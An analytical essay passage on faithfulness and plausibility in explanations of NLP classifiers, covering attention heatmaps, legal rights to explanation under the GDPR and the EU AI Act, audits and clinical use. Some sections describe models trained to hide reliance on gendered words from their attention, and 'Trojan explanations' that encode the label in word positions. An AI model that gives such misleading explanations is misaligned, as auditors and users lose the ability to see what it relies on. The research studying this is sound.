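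Annotators also disagree about which words matter. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Mihaila reports agreement of 0.84 for sentiment, 0.64 for grammar and 0.46 for hate speech, probably the task with the highest stakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, produced the training marks for sentiment and grammar. Mihaila acknowledges that ExpNet's explanations reflect how annotators reason and are not ground truth, that annotators from different demographic groups may mark different words, and that he has not tested whether the explanations help users.

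A more serious limitation is that he trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT classified correctly. On those texts, a person's reasons for the label may resemble the model's. But an auditor is probably most interested in the model's mistakes. If a classifier labels a harmless message hateful because of a word that occurs mostly in one dialect, annotators will have marked no reasons for that label, because they would not have chosen it.

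### The judge and the imagined heatmap

Before ExpNet, Jacovi and Goldberg described a similar kind of explanation in their paper on faithfulness. A separate component learns from sentences written by people, then writes a sentence to justify a classifier's decision. Its justifications are likely to be plausible, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Suppose the explanation lists three recent arrests, but the score depends mostly on the defendant's age. An implausible explanation would have made the judge suspicious, but this one gives the judge no reason to ask about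 age, and it may make the score look like independent confirmation of the judge's existing concern about the arrests. Even experts tend to trust explanations too much, according to work by Kaur and colleagues (2019) that Jacovi and Goldberg cite.

Their imagined heatmap shades content words when the classifier is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with it, so its plausibility has value, but only because how good the heatmap looks correlates with whether the output is correct. A green or red light beside the output would help users just as much without explaining the output. Plausibility can therefore be useful as a signal of confidence, provided that someone has checked that the signal is reliable.

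In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility should not be a goal. They draw on Tim Miller's survey of how people explain things to list purposes of explanation, including learning, checking that someone has understood, teaching, assigning blame, and justifying or persuading. Persuasion serves the person giving the explanation, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision and has no interest in being convinced of a wrong one. A system designed to be plausible therefore serves a different aim from its user's. They compare this with the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie, and conclude that pursuing plausibility in explanations of AI is an ethical issue.

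A classifier doesn't intend to deceive anyone, so the comparison with lying fits its designers better. The argument also applies to persuasion and, where designers optimise for it, to agreement, but not to whether an explanation makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want users to understand the steps that led to a decision and then judge for themselves whether those steps were reasonable.

### What people think of attention heatmaps

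*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) tests many tasks to reconcile contradictory findings about attention, and presents a manual evaluation as further support for its claim that attention is interpretable. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 review, reports that in tasks involving two texts, attention weights were consistent with both other importance scores and human evaluation.

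The human evaluation is limited evidence of interpretability, because people who approve of a heatmap confirm only that it makes sense to them. In the two-text tasks, evidence that the model depended on the highlighted words has to come from the other tests.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured both plausibility and faithfulness in the same models. Their classifiers predicted how one party in a sentence feels about or affects another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the relation between socialized medicine and Medicare is negative because of "hurt". An ordinary LSTM with attention typically put its weight on the target, Medicare. Zhong and colleagues then trained the attention to match the words that people had marked. They spread the desired weight equally over those words and penalised the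 model for attention that differed from it.

Zhong and colleagues' first dataset, MPQA, consists mostly of opinions, and people had marked more than four words per relation on average. They took 40 examples from each of five rounds of training and testing, all of which both the ordinary and the trained model had classified correctly with confidence above 0.5. They showed crowd workers the two heatmaps and asked whether each was a sensible explanation and, if both were, which was better.

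In about 700 judgements, workers found the ordinary heatmap sensible 87.9 per cent of the time and the trained one 93.3 per cent. They rated the trained heatmap better in 34.7 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary one better in 18.0 per cent, and the rest were draws. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study did not include randomly shaded heatmaps for comparison, so it is unclear how much these high approval rates mean.

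Zhong and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing each word in turn with a neutral marker. They treated the word whose replacement reduced the model's confidence most as the most influential, then went down the words in order of attention until they reached it. With the trained attention, they reached it after 17 words on average, and the words ranked above it held 69 per cent of the attention, compared with about 50 per cent for a random ordering. People found heatmaps of this attention sensible more than nine times in ten, but the heatmaps were worse than chance at locating the most influential word.

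Training did make attention faithful on the other dataset, GFBF, which records whether one party or event is good or bad for another. The marks people made in GFBF average fewer than two words. The table shows how many words one must go through, in order of attention, before reaching the word people marked or the word that most influenced the model.

| Marks used in training | Words to reach the marked word | Words to reach the influential word, correct predictions | Words to reach the influential word, wrong predictions |
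|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 8.46 | 8.71 |
| 100 examples | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.24 |
| All examples | 1.55 | 2.02 | 2.68 |

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the long marks caused the failure on MPQA. In one example people marked "dissatisfaction over", so the training target gives "over" as much weight as "dissatisfaction", although the model may not need "over". This can be only part of the reason, because a few unneeded words in each mark would put only a few words ahead of the influential one, and the average was 16. Either the model's attention often missed the marked words altogether, or the model often relied on a word that nobody had marked.

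The training that succeeded on GFBF produced a new model that relies more on the words people would use, not a more accurate account of the original model. The new model is also more accurate (88.7 per cent against 80.4 when the classifier had only to choose between good and bad). Agreement with people can therefore be worth pursuing when designing a model, but the two datasets show that the resulting model's attention weights still need a separate test of faithfulness.

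### Agreement as evidence of faithfulness

Basu and Chakraborty found that, on e-SNLI, an explanation's overlap with human marks had almost no correlation with its win rate against random tokens (the table gives the figures). If explanations that match human marks were usually faithful, agreement would be a convenient test even for people who care only about an explanation's accuracy.

| Model | Explanation | Correlation | Examples |
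|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Attention | 0.016 | 462 |
| GPT-2 | Gradients | −0.018 | 493 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Attention | 0.033 | 370 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Gradients | 0.019 | 487 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 0.016 | 351 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradients | 0.012 | 485 |

Even at the largest of these correlations, overlap would account for only about 0.1% of the variation in win rates. Basu and Chakraborty point out that with about 400 examples they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.14 or more, so a weak relationship may exist, but it would be too weak to use for deciding which explanations to believe.

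The GPT-2 rows are poor evidence, though. In a separate experiment with differently worded prompts, GPT-2 got 31 to 34 per cent of e-SNLI answers right, about chance for three options. The human marks show which words justify the correct answer, and there is no reason to expect a model that is guessing to rely on the same words. Basu and Chakraborty do not report the other two models' accuracy on this dataset. A fairer test would use models that do the task well and analyse their right and wrong answers separately, since agreement might be informative for the right ones.

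The lack of correlation also means that faithful explanations were no less likely to match human marks than unfaithful ones, so at least in these models nobody has to give up one property to get the other.

### Words that people would rather not see

Heatmaps that agree with human marks or seem sensible are most misleading when a model relies on something its designers or users would find unacceptable. Pruthi and colleagues trained models that relied on gendered words their heatmaps did not show. Suppose such a model shortlists job applicants. People asked to mark the reasons for inviting a candidate would mark "ten years' experience" and leave out "he". A heatmap that hid the gendered word would therefore agree better with human marks than one that showed it, and would probably seem more sensible to readers. Deleting "he" and rerunning the model could expose the problem, but asking people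 about the heatmap could not.

Pruthi and colleagues hid the words deliberately, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe how the same thing could happen by accident in a model that has learned to imitate human marks. One part of the model, the selector, chooses some words of the text, and another part, the predictor, decides from those words alone. In their hypothetical example, the model wrongly classifies the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative because "Iran" was associated with negative reviews in its training data. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

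People avoid marking a country's name as a reason to dislike a film, so a selector trained on the words they mark learns to send the predictor "disappointed" instead. The predictor then returns "negative". By the usual standard this explanation is faithful, because "disappointed" was the only word the predictor saw. But a reader would conclude that the model had made an innocent mistake about one word, when it had reacted to the mention of Iran.

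### Matching what people read into an explanation

This example led Jacovi and Goldberg to revise their account of what a good explanation needs. They draw on psychology research that divides explanation into two parts. Causal attribution is working out the chain of events that led to a decision. Social attribution is reading beliefs and aims into it, as when someone says that a woman drank water because she was thirsty. People do this readily, even with animated shapes, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. Someone who sees a translation system repeatedly render "doctor" as a man may conclude that the system believes all doctors are men.

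Faithfulness covers only the causal part, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose aligned faithfulness. An explanation has aligned faithfulness if it accurately describes the causes of the decision and the model behaves as people infer from the explanation. For example, if people see highlighted words and assume that the model summarised the text before deciding, the model must have done so.

"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution" argues that people read highlighted words either as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support it. A model that selects words and then predicts from them seems to offer a summary. But if its selector learns from the same task, the selector can decide first and then choose words that will lead the predictor to the same decision.

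The selector may even pass the category to the predictor in code. It could highlight the start of a text for one category and the end for another, so that the predictor could infer the category from the position without using the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations. To see whether they were possible, they trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On film reviews, it was right 69 per cent of the time for one model, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On news articles in four categories, it was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time for three models, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

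One of the three was FRESH, which Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace designed together after their dispute. It trains the selector and the predictor separately. On film reviews its figure was 54 per cent. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the predictors used the positions. Positions might reveal the decision even if the predictor ignores them, for example if unfavourable reviews tend to put their complaints at the end. But the result weakens Jain and Wallace's suggestion that selected words are responsible for the output by construction, because a reader who knows that the predictor depends on the selected text may still be wrong about which feature of that text it depends on.

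Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy reverses the order, so the predictor reads the whole text and decides before the selector picks any words. A final step checks that the predictor makes the same decision from the selected words alone. Those words are then certainly evidence for the decision, in the sense that they are enough to produce it. The method doesn't reduce accuracy, since the decision still uses the full text.

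This guarantee is weak when many words would pass the test. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that "nice", highlighted in a long and mixed review of a book holder, would be trivial evidence even under the new scheme. To find more informative words, they have the user name an alternative category, then look for the smallest addition that stops the model from choosing it. One model labelled a news story about a fault in Siemens telephones as science and technology, when the correct label was business. Given only the body of the story, the model chose business, but adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed its answer to science and technology.

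The remedy doesn't fully solve the problem of the Iranian film. The predictor would still call the review negative because of "Iran", the selector could still offer "disappointed", and the check would pass as long as "disappointed" alone also led to "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg would reply that the highlight is now presented only as supporting evidence. That is correct, but it helps only readers who understand it that way. They drew their list of likely readings from their own argument and the psychological literature, and did not ask users how they understood the highlights. Whether an explanation is aligned depends partly on how readers understand it, so researchers need to run an experiment in which they ask readers what they think it means and then check whether the readers are right. A study of whether people find a heatmap convincing doesn't test this.

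### A part of explanation or a condition of being understood

If plausibility were part of what makes something an explanation, an implausible explanation would be defective even if it were accurate. Serrano and Smith seem to hold this view, since they require explanations to make sense to people as well as to give the true reasons. "Make sense" could mean that an explanation is comprehensible or that it presents a good reason. A doctor who learns that a model predicted diabetes from the hospital's name understands the explanation but finds the reason absurd. If an explanation had to present a good reason, nobody could explain a bad decision. If it only has to be comprehensible, the doctor has received a good explanation, even though the model is bad.

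An account seems to need comprehensibility to be understood, but not to be accurate. An accurate list of every attention weight that a large language model computes for a text is equally accurate for every reader, but it explains nothing to a patient and little to an engineer. Jacovi and Goldberg write that causal and social attribution together complete the process of explaining. On that view, an accurate account has not yet explained anything to an audience that misreads it. The two views differ mainly over whether to call the misread account an explanation. Both require accuracy and recognise that it is not enough for the reader.

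Neither gives persuasion or agreement a similar role. Once an explanation has been shown to be faithful, its agreement with human marks is useful evidence about the model, as with the hospital's name. Persuasion should follow from evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a reader persuaded without it gains nothing except, perhaps, the comfort that Riedl describes.

Riedl's rationales can be as inaccurate as the judge's explanation, but only the judge believes the explanation describes how the model worked. A rationale is harmless only as long as people remember that it isn't meant to do that, and fluent first-person wording probably makes this harder to remember.

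The same shading can therefore be aligned or misaligned depending on its caption. A heatmap of "slow plot, brilliant acting" with the caption "share of the weighted average taken from each position" is accurate, and few people would read much more into it. If the caption were "why the classifier liked this film", readers would probably find the same heatmap more convincing, but they would believe something about the classifier that the weights alone do not establish.

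## Which definition fits which use

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues distinguish attention weights, which they call evidence, from the meaning someone gives them, which they call an interpretation (*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, 2022). The same weights can be good enough for one use and misleading for another.

How strict a criterion should be depends on how people will use the explanation and which mistake would harm them. An explanation can include a factor that did not affect the output or omit one that did. An engineer who tests every included factor loses a few minutes on a false one. An auditor who approves a system because its explanations include no forbidden factors may approve a discriminatory system if the explanations omitted one.

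### Finding the relevant passage

Someone who wants to find a passage will read it and judge it for herself, so she may not need an accurate account of the model. In medical coding, for example, a program might propose the code for accidents at home and highlight "slipped on the kitchen floor" in a hospital note of 1,858 tokens, the average length of the diabetes notes that Wiegreffe and Pinter used. The coder reads those words and the sentences around them, about 60 tokens, and accepts the code.

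If the highlighted passage doesn't settle the matter, she reads the remaining 1,798 tokens. If the highlight settles four cases in five, she reads an average of 60 + 0.2 × 1,798 tokens. That is about 420 tokens, or 23 per cent of the note. If it settles only half of them, she reads about 960 tokens, or 52 per cent. A useless highlight adds almost nothing to her reading, because she would have read the whole note without it.

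Now suppose that the program proposed the code because the note came from a ward that treats many falls, and that a separate search tool chose the highlight. The highlight is unfaithful to the model, but the coder's decision is still sound because it rests on the note. The right test for such highlights is whether they match the passages trained coders would choose. ExpNet, which learned to predict the words people mark, would suit this job, though it is a poor tool for auditing.

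The coder's main risk is a passage that is relevant but misleading. One passage may say the patient fell in the kitchen, while another, three pages later, records that the patient's daughter corrected the story and the fall happened at work. A coder who reads only the first will accept the wrong code. The program should therefore show passages that count against the code as well as those that support it. This requires a complete account of the evidence in the note, not of the model's reasoning.

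Highlights also cannot help when the evidence is that something is missing from the note. Of the 1,614 notes in Wiegreffe and Pinter's diabetes test set, 1,295 belong to patients without the diagnosis, so most of those contain no passage to highlight. If the coder starts accepting codes because the highlights look sensible, without reading the highlighted text, she is relying on the program and needs to know whether it is reliable.

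### Debugging a model

An engineer debugging a model wants to change it so that it stops making a certain mistake. Rizzo and colleagues point out that a classifier could tell pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon by either the animals' anatomy or their habitat. Suppose the classifier labels a zebra at a river as a salmon, and the heatmap is dark over the water. The engineer suspects that the classifier relies on habitat, pastes the same zebra onto a savannah, and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the engineer knows from the experiment, not the heatmap, that the background was causally necessary for the mistake.

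The engineer tests the causes the heatmap suggests, so it only has to be better than guessing. If there are 20 possible causes and she tests them in random order, she needs 10.5 tests on average to find the right one. An explanation that always ranks the right cause among the first five, but at a random position, cuts the average to three, even though its top-ranked cause is wrong four times in five.

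The standard should be higher when a suspected cause takes longer to test. Pasting a zebra onto a new background takes minutes, but if the only test is to retrain a large model for two weeks, a false lead wastes two weeks. Before retraining, the engineer would want evidence that the method had found the real cause in similar cases.

An engineer looking for bugs in a classifier doesn't need the only explanation, at least at first. The classifier may use both stripes and water, and after she removes its reliance on water, she can test again to see whether it uses something else, such as grass. Requiring plausibility is more likely to hinder her than help, because if she dismissed odd-looking heatmaps, she would dismiss the ones that reveal bugs. She does still need to understand what a heatmap shows.

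Wiegreffe and Pinter also mention choosing an architecture as a possible use of attention. Their comparison with equal weights helps directly with that choice and doesn't require interpreting a heatmap.

### Contesting a decision

A person who contests a decision will present the explanation to someone else, perhaps a court. If the explanation includes a factor that played no part in the decision, her case may fail. Leaving out a factor may do no harm if the remaining ones are enough to overturn the decision.

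The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 12(1) requires the information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Article 22(3) lets people ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

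The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) interprets these provisions. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman (CK in the judgment) a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her too poorly. The company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The court in Vienna saw clear indications that this information was untrue, since the actual assessment had led to the refusal. If so, CK received an explanation that was easy to understand but false.

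The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, which requires a faithful explanation. If the actual result differed from the one CK received, the company has to explain how the actual result came about.

The explanation must also be intelligible. The judges ruled out sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. They added that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. An organisation that cannot describe its system both accurately and simply therefore seems unable to meet the duty, and perhaps should not let that system make such decisions alone. Sending someone the attention weights of a large language model would be accurate but, like the formula, not concise and intelligible enough.

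An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice suggested instead that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This information about causal necessity can be short.

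The judges had framed the question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive" explanation, but their answer requires "relevant information" instead. They required that she be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision. She must also be able to understand how the company used them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The law thus requires a full list of the data but not a full account of the calculation.

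The list matters because a company can choose among several true statements about what would have changed the result. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 50, and an applicant scores 46. An extra €200 a month in income would have added 5 points, and an address in another district would have added 6. The lender truthfully tells her that the extra income would have reversed the decision. If her recorded income is correct, this gives her nothing to contest, though she might have had a strong objection to losing points for her address. She needs only one factor that would have reversed the decision, but it must be one she can dispute. With the list of data, she can at least ask about the address.

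The factor doesn't have to be something the applicant could change. "You would have got the loan if you had been ten years older" is useless advice for next time, but it may be what she needs to challenge the decision.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the decision really rested on the information she received. The Court of Justice required an accurate explanation but did not say that she must be able to verify it herself. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The requirement of faithfulness is therefore strict, but in such cases perhaps only an official can test whether it is met.

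Article 86 of the EU AI Act, whose text appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that organisations base on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in employment, education or access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

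Unlike Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that an official makes with a system's help. A faithful explanation therefore has to cover what the official did with the output. If a benefits officer ignored the system's score, an accurate heatmap would not explain why the claimant lost. Article 86 contains no phrase like "actually applied", though an inaccurate explanation could hardly be meaningful. The phrase "main elements" suggests that the explanation doesn't have to be complete. The right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR will often take precedence for fully automated decisions.

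It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The article applies from 2 August 2026, and the amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, do not change its wording. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), those amendments postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027.

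### Auditing for forbidden features

An auditor wants to know whether a system uses a forbidden feature. For example, Article 22(4) of the GDPR forbids, with narrow exceptions, fully automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as ethnic origin or health. A false alarm is unpleasant for the company, but further tests can clear it. If the explanation omits a forbidden feature, there may be nothing to prompt those tests.

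Suppose a classifier scores job applicants and shortlists those whose total is above zero. It starts at −2.5, then adds 3 points for ten years' experience, 2 for having led a team, and 1 if anything shows that the applicant is a man, however many signs there are. Applicant A has ten years' experience and has led a team, while applicant B has led a team but lacks ten years' experience. Both applications contain the word "his" and mention a men's rugby club. An auditor who does not know the rule deletes words to see what happens.

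| Change to the application | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5, invited | 0.5, invited |
| Delete "his" | 3.5, invited | 0.5, invited |
| Delete "men's" | 3.5, invited | 0.5, invited |
| Delete both | 2.5, invited | −0.5, rejected |

A company that had to explain why it invited A could say "because of ten years' experience". That factor alone gives a total of 0.5, which was enough for an invitation. This is a correct sufficient rationale and would satisfy A, but an auditor who accepted it would not find out about the point for men.

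Asking whether gender was causally necessary for A's invitation doesn't reveal it either, because A would have been invited anyway. It is more useful to ask whether gender affected the score. Deleting only "his" suggests that it didn't, because "men's" still earns the point. The auditor has to change all the signs of gender together. If she can see the scores, she will then find a difference of 1 for both applicants.

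Without the scores, she will see a difference only in borderline cases like B's. If such cases make up 2 per cent of applications, a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none. She would need a sample of 149 to bring that risk below 5 per cent.

She could do all this without any explanation, and she shouldn't rely on a heatmap the company supplies, since Pruthi's work showed that a model can be trained to put little attention on gendered words it still uses. But she can only test the features she thinks of, and the classifier may have learned, for example, that applicants who mention a certain school are usually men. An explanation method that lists everything with a noticeable effect on the score can help her find such proxies. She can tolerate many false entries on the list as long as nothing important is missing.

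Something like exclusivity matters most in audits, because many sufficient rationales can be true of the same decision and a company can choose whichever looks best. A complete list of influential factors, at an agreed level of detail, removes that choice. Auditors also have to agree in advance on how to disable a feature and measure its effect, since Mahale showed that small differences in these settings can lead to contradictory statements about the same model.

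EU law is stricter about completeness when an explanation goes to a regulator than when it goes to the person concerned. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies to explain certain AI systems and give it access to them, including systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company that answers a request from the Office with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information risks a fine, whereas CK was entitled only to relevant information.

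The Future of Life Institute's text of the amendments also includes a provision that makes audits easier by allowing companies, exceptionally and subject to safeguards, to process special categories of data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without data on applicants' ethnic origin, an auditor can change the words that seem to reveal it, but she cannot easily discover that an unexpected word works as a proxy for it.

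### Helping a professional decide

A doctor who consults a model has to decide how far to rely on it for a particular patient. An explanation harms her if it leads her to accept a wrong output or reject a right one. She also uses explanations to decide what to do next, and mistakes in that decision can do harm too.

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied explanations of this kind for his models, which predicted whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Many patients haven't had all the tests that such models use, because some, such as an amyloid PET scan or a spinal fluid analysis, are expensive or invasive. The model then fills the gap with a substitute value, and the explanation may assign credit to a test the patient never had. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution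 and measures it as a share of all the credit. If the explanation assigns 0.14 to cognitive tests, 0.10 to an MRI scan and 0.06 to a missing PET scan, the phantom share is 0.06/0.30, or 20 per cent.

He took 307 patients with complete records, hid every combination of four costly tests, and then restored the hidden results to see what changed. Under five ways of handling missing data, the phantom share was between 12 and 23 per cent. With all four tests missing, it rose to between 28 and 45 per cent.

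Four language models then turned these explanations into 51,200 reports for clinicians. The three models with publicly available weights acknowledged missing tests in only 48 per cent of cases without special instructions, but in 88 per cent when the prompt named those tests.

Kamalov points out that the most useful sentence in such a report is often about which test to order next. The reports stated whether a missing test would materially change the prediction, but these statements were right in only 27 to 41 per cent of cases. Each statement amounts to a yes or a no, so random guessing would have been more accurate. When a program checked the statements against the predictive model and had them corrected, accuracy rose to 69 per cent for the three open models and 99.9 per cent for the fourth, proprietary model. The checks improved accuracy much less for statements about whether a factor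 had raised or lowered the prediction.

Kamalov's results are a good reason to require faithfulness and causal necessity here. "A PET scan would change this prognosis" is a claim about what the model would do with more information. If it is false, the patient may have an expensive, unnecessary scan or miss one that mattered. Clinicians may not notice such an error on their own. Kamalov cites earlier work in which intensive care clinicians preferred such reports to other presentations even though the reports contained unsupported statements.

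However, he measured the reports and not the decisions that clinicians would make after reading them. Measuring the effect on decisions takes a controlled experiment in which some professionals see only the output and others also see the explanation. The results are easy to misread.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. When the doctor overrides it, her own judgement is right in 70 per cent of the cases the model gets right and 60 per cent of those it gets wrong. The table shows three invented conditions.

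| Condition | Accepts right outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | Correct decisions in 100 cases | Correct decisions in the 20 cases the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 70% | 70% | 76.4 | 3.6 |
| Explanation that only raises trust | 90% | 90% | 78.8 | 1.2 |
| Explanation that helps her spot errors | 90% | 50% | 83.6 | 6.0 |

An experiment that reported only the average would show a 2.4-point improvement from the trust-raising explanation. But that explanation improved her decisions only because the model is better than she is, and it took away most of her ability to correct the model's mistakes. She would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every output without an explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to report results for right and wrong outputs separately. A survey of how much the doctors trusted the system would not help, since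 trust rises in both cases.

Rizzo and colleagues consider faithfulness essential in biomedicine and plausibility "important (yet not indispensable)". That seems right if plausibility means that the doctor can easily understand the explanation. Persuasive explanations help her only if they are more persuasive when the model's output is right, as Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical heatmaps are.

A doctor with ten minutes for a patient is probably better off with the two or three factors that mattered most and a correct statement of what is missing. She doesn't need the only explanation or a complete one.

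Much of this is unnecessary when a professional can check the answer directly. Sun's thesis includes a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's fact-checking verdicts. A fact-checker who can read the source is in much the same position as the medical coder. The doctor cannot check the answer directly, because nobody can look up whether a patient will develop dementia in three years.

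### Learning how a network computes

A researcher who studies how a network works has no particular decision to make. Other researchers will build on what she publishes, so a false claim does a lot of harm, while an incomplete one does little if she presents it as incomplete. For example, the claim "this head copies the name into the answer" can be true and valuable even if it leaves the other 143 heads of GPT-2 small unexplained.

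Rizzo and colleagues describe a model as a chain of steps and define the explanatory potential of a piece of evidence as how much of that chain it influences. In the LSTM classifiers of 2019, the attention weights influence only the last steps, the averaging and the output. They therefore cannot explain anything the encoder did earlier, even if they accurately explain those last steps.

Necessity is too weak as the only causal test for this use, because backup heads can take over when someone removes a head that the model was using. A claim about a mechanism should correctly predict the effects of several interventions, including some that the researcher did not use to develop it. She works towards exclusivity by testing rival accounts against each other at her chosen level of detail, but a partial account can still be useful before she has ruled out every rival.

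She should be more suspicious of a plausible explanation than other users are, because people readily attribute aims to systems. For example, "The head is looking for the subject of the sentence" is easy to remember, but the head may only be attending to the first capitalised word.

### The six uses compared

| Use | Exclusivity | Causal necessity | Faithfulness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
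| Finding a passage | Not needed, but show conflicting passages | Not needed | Not needed if the reader checks the passage | Agreement with trained readers is the main test |
| Debugging | Not needed at first | Tested afterwards by experiment | Better than guessing, and more if tests are costly | Comprehensible; agreement can hide bugs |
| Contesting a decision | Not needed, but list all the data used | One change that would reverse the decision | Strict for everything stated | Comprehensible to a lay person |
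| Auditing | Needed in the form of completeness | Any effect on the score, even if the verdict stays the same | Strict, especially about omissions | Comprehensible; persuasion is a risk |
| Helping a professional | Not needed | Needed for claims about missing information | Strict for whatever she acts on | Comprehensible; persuasive only when the output is right |
| Learning how a network computes | A goal, at a stated level of detail | Needed, with other interventions | Strictest | Comprehensible to specialists |

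Someone who cares only about outcomes would say that professionals don't need faithful explanations, because if an explanation leads doctors to better decisions, it hardly matters whether it describes the model. This is a respectable view, and a well-run experiment could support it for a particular hospital. But if the hospital starts to treat a different population, the way an unfaithful explanation looks may, without anyone noticing, stop indicating whether the model is right. A faithful explanation can fail too, but it would still show the doctor what the model had relied on.

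A consumer organisation would probably want exclusivity to give more to people who contest decisions, because a lender that chooses which reversing change to report can choose the one that is hardest to dispute. The organisation could demand a list of every change that would have reversed the decision by itself. Lenders would reply that the list might be long, and the judges in CK's case did insist on concise explanations. The organisation seems to have the better argument when a score is built from a dozen factors, since the full list would fit on a page, but the lender seems to have the better argument when a language model has read a long letter.

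A hospital manager might object to the entry for faithfulness in passage-finding. The coder doesn't need to know why the program proposed a code, but the manager may look at a month of highlights to judge whether the program can work unsupervised. Highlights from a separate search tool would then mislead the manager, though not the coder.

The entry for causal necessity in auditing is also open to dispute, as applicant A's case shows. The classifier gave A a point for being a man, but A would have been invited without it. A lawyer for the company could therefore argue that the decision was not based on gender, which is a reasonable use of the words for A's invitation alone. But an auditor is judging the classifier, and the rule that gave A the point also got B an interview.
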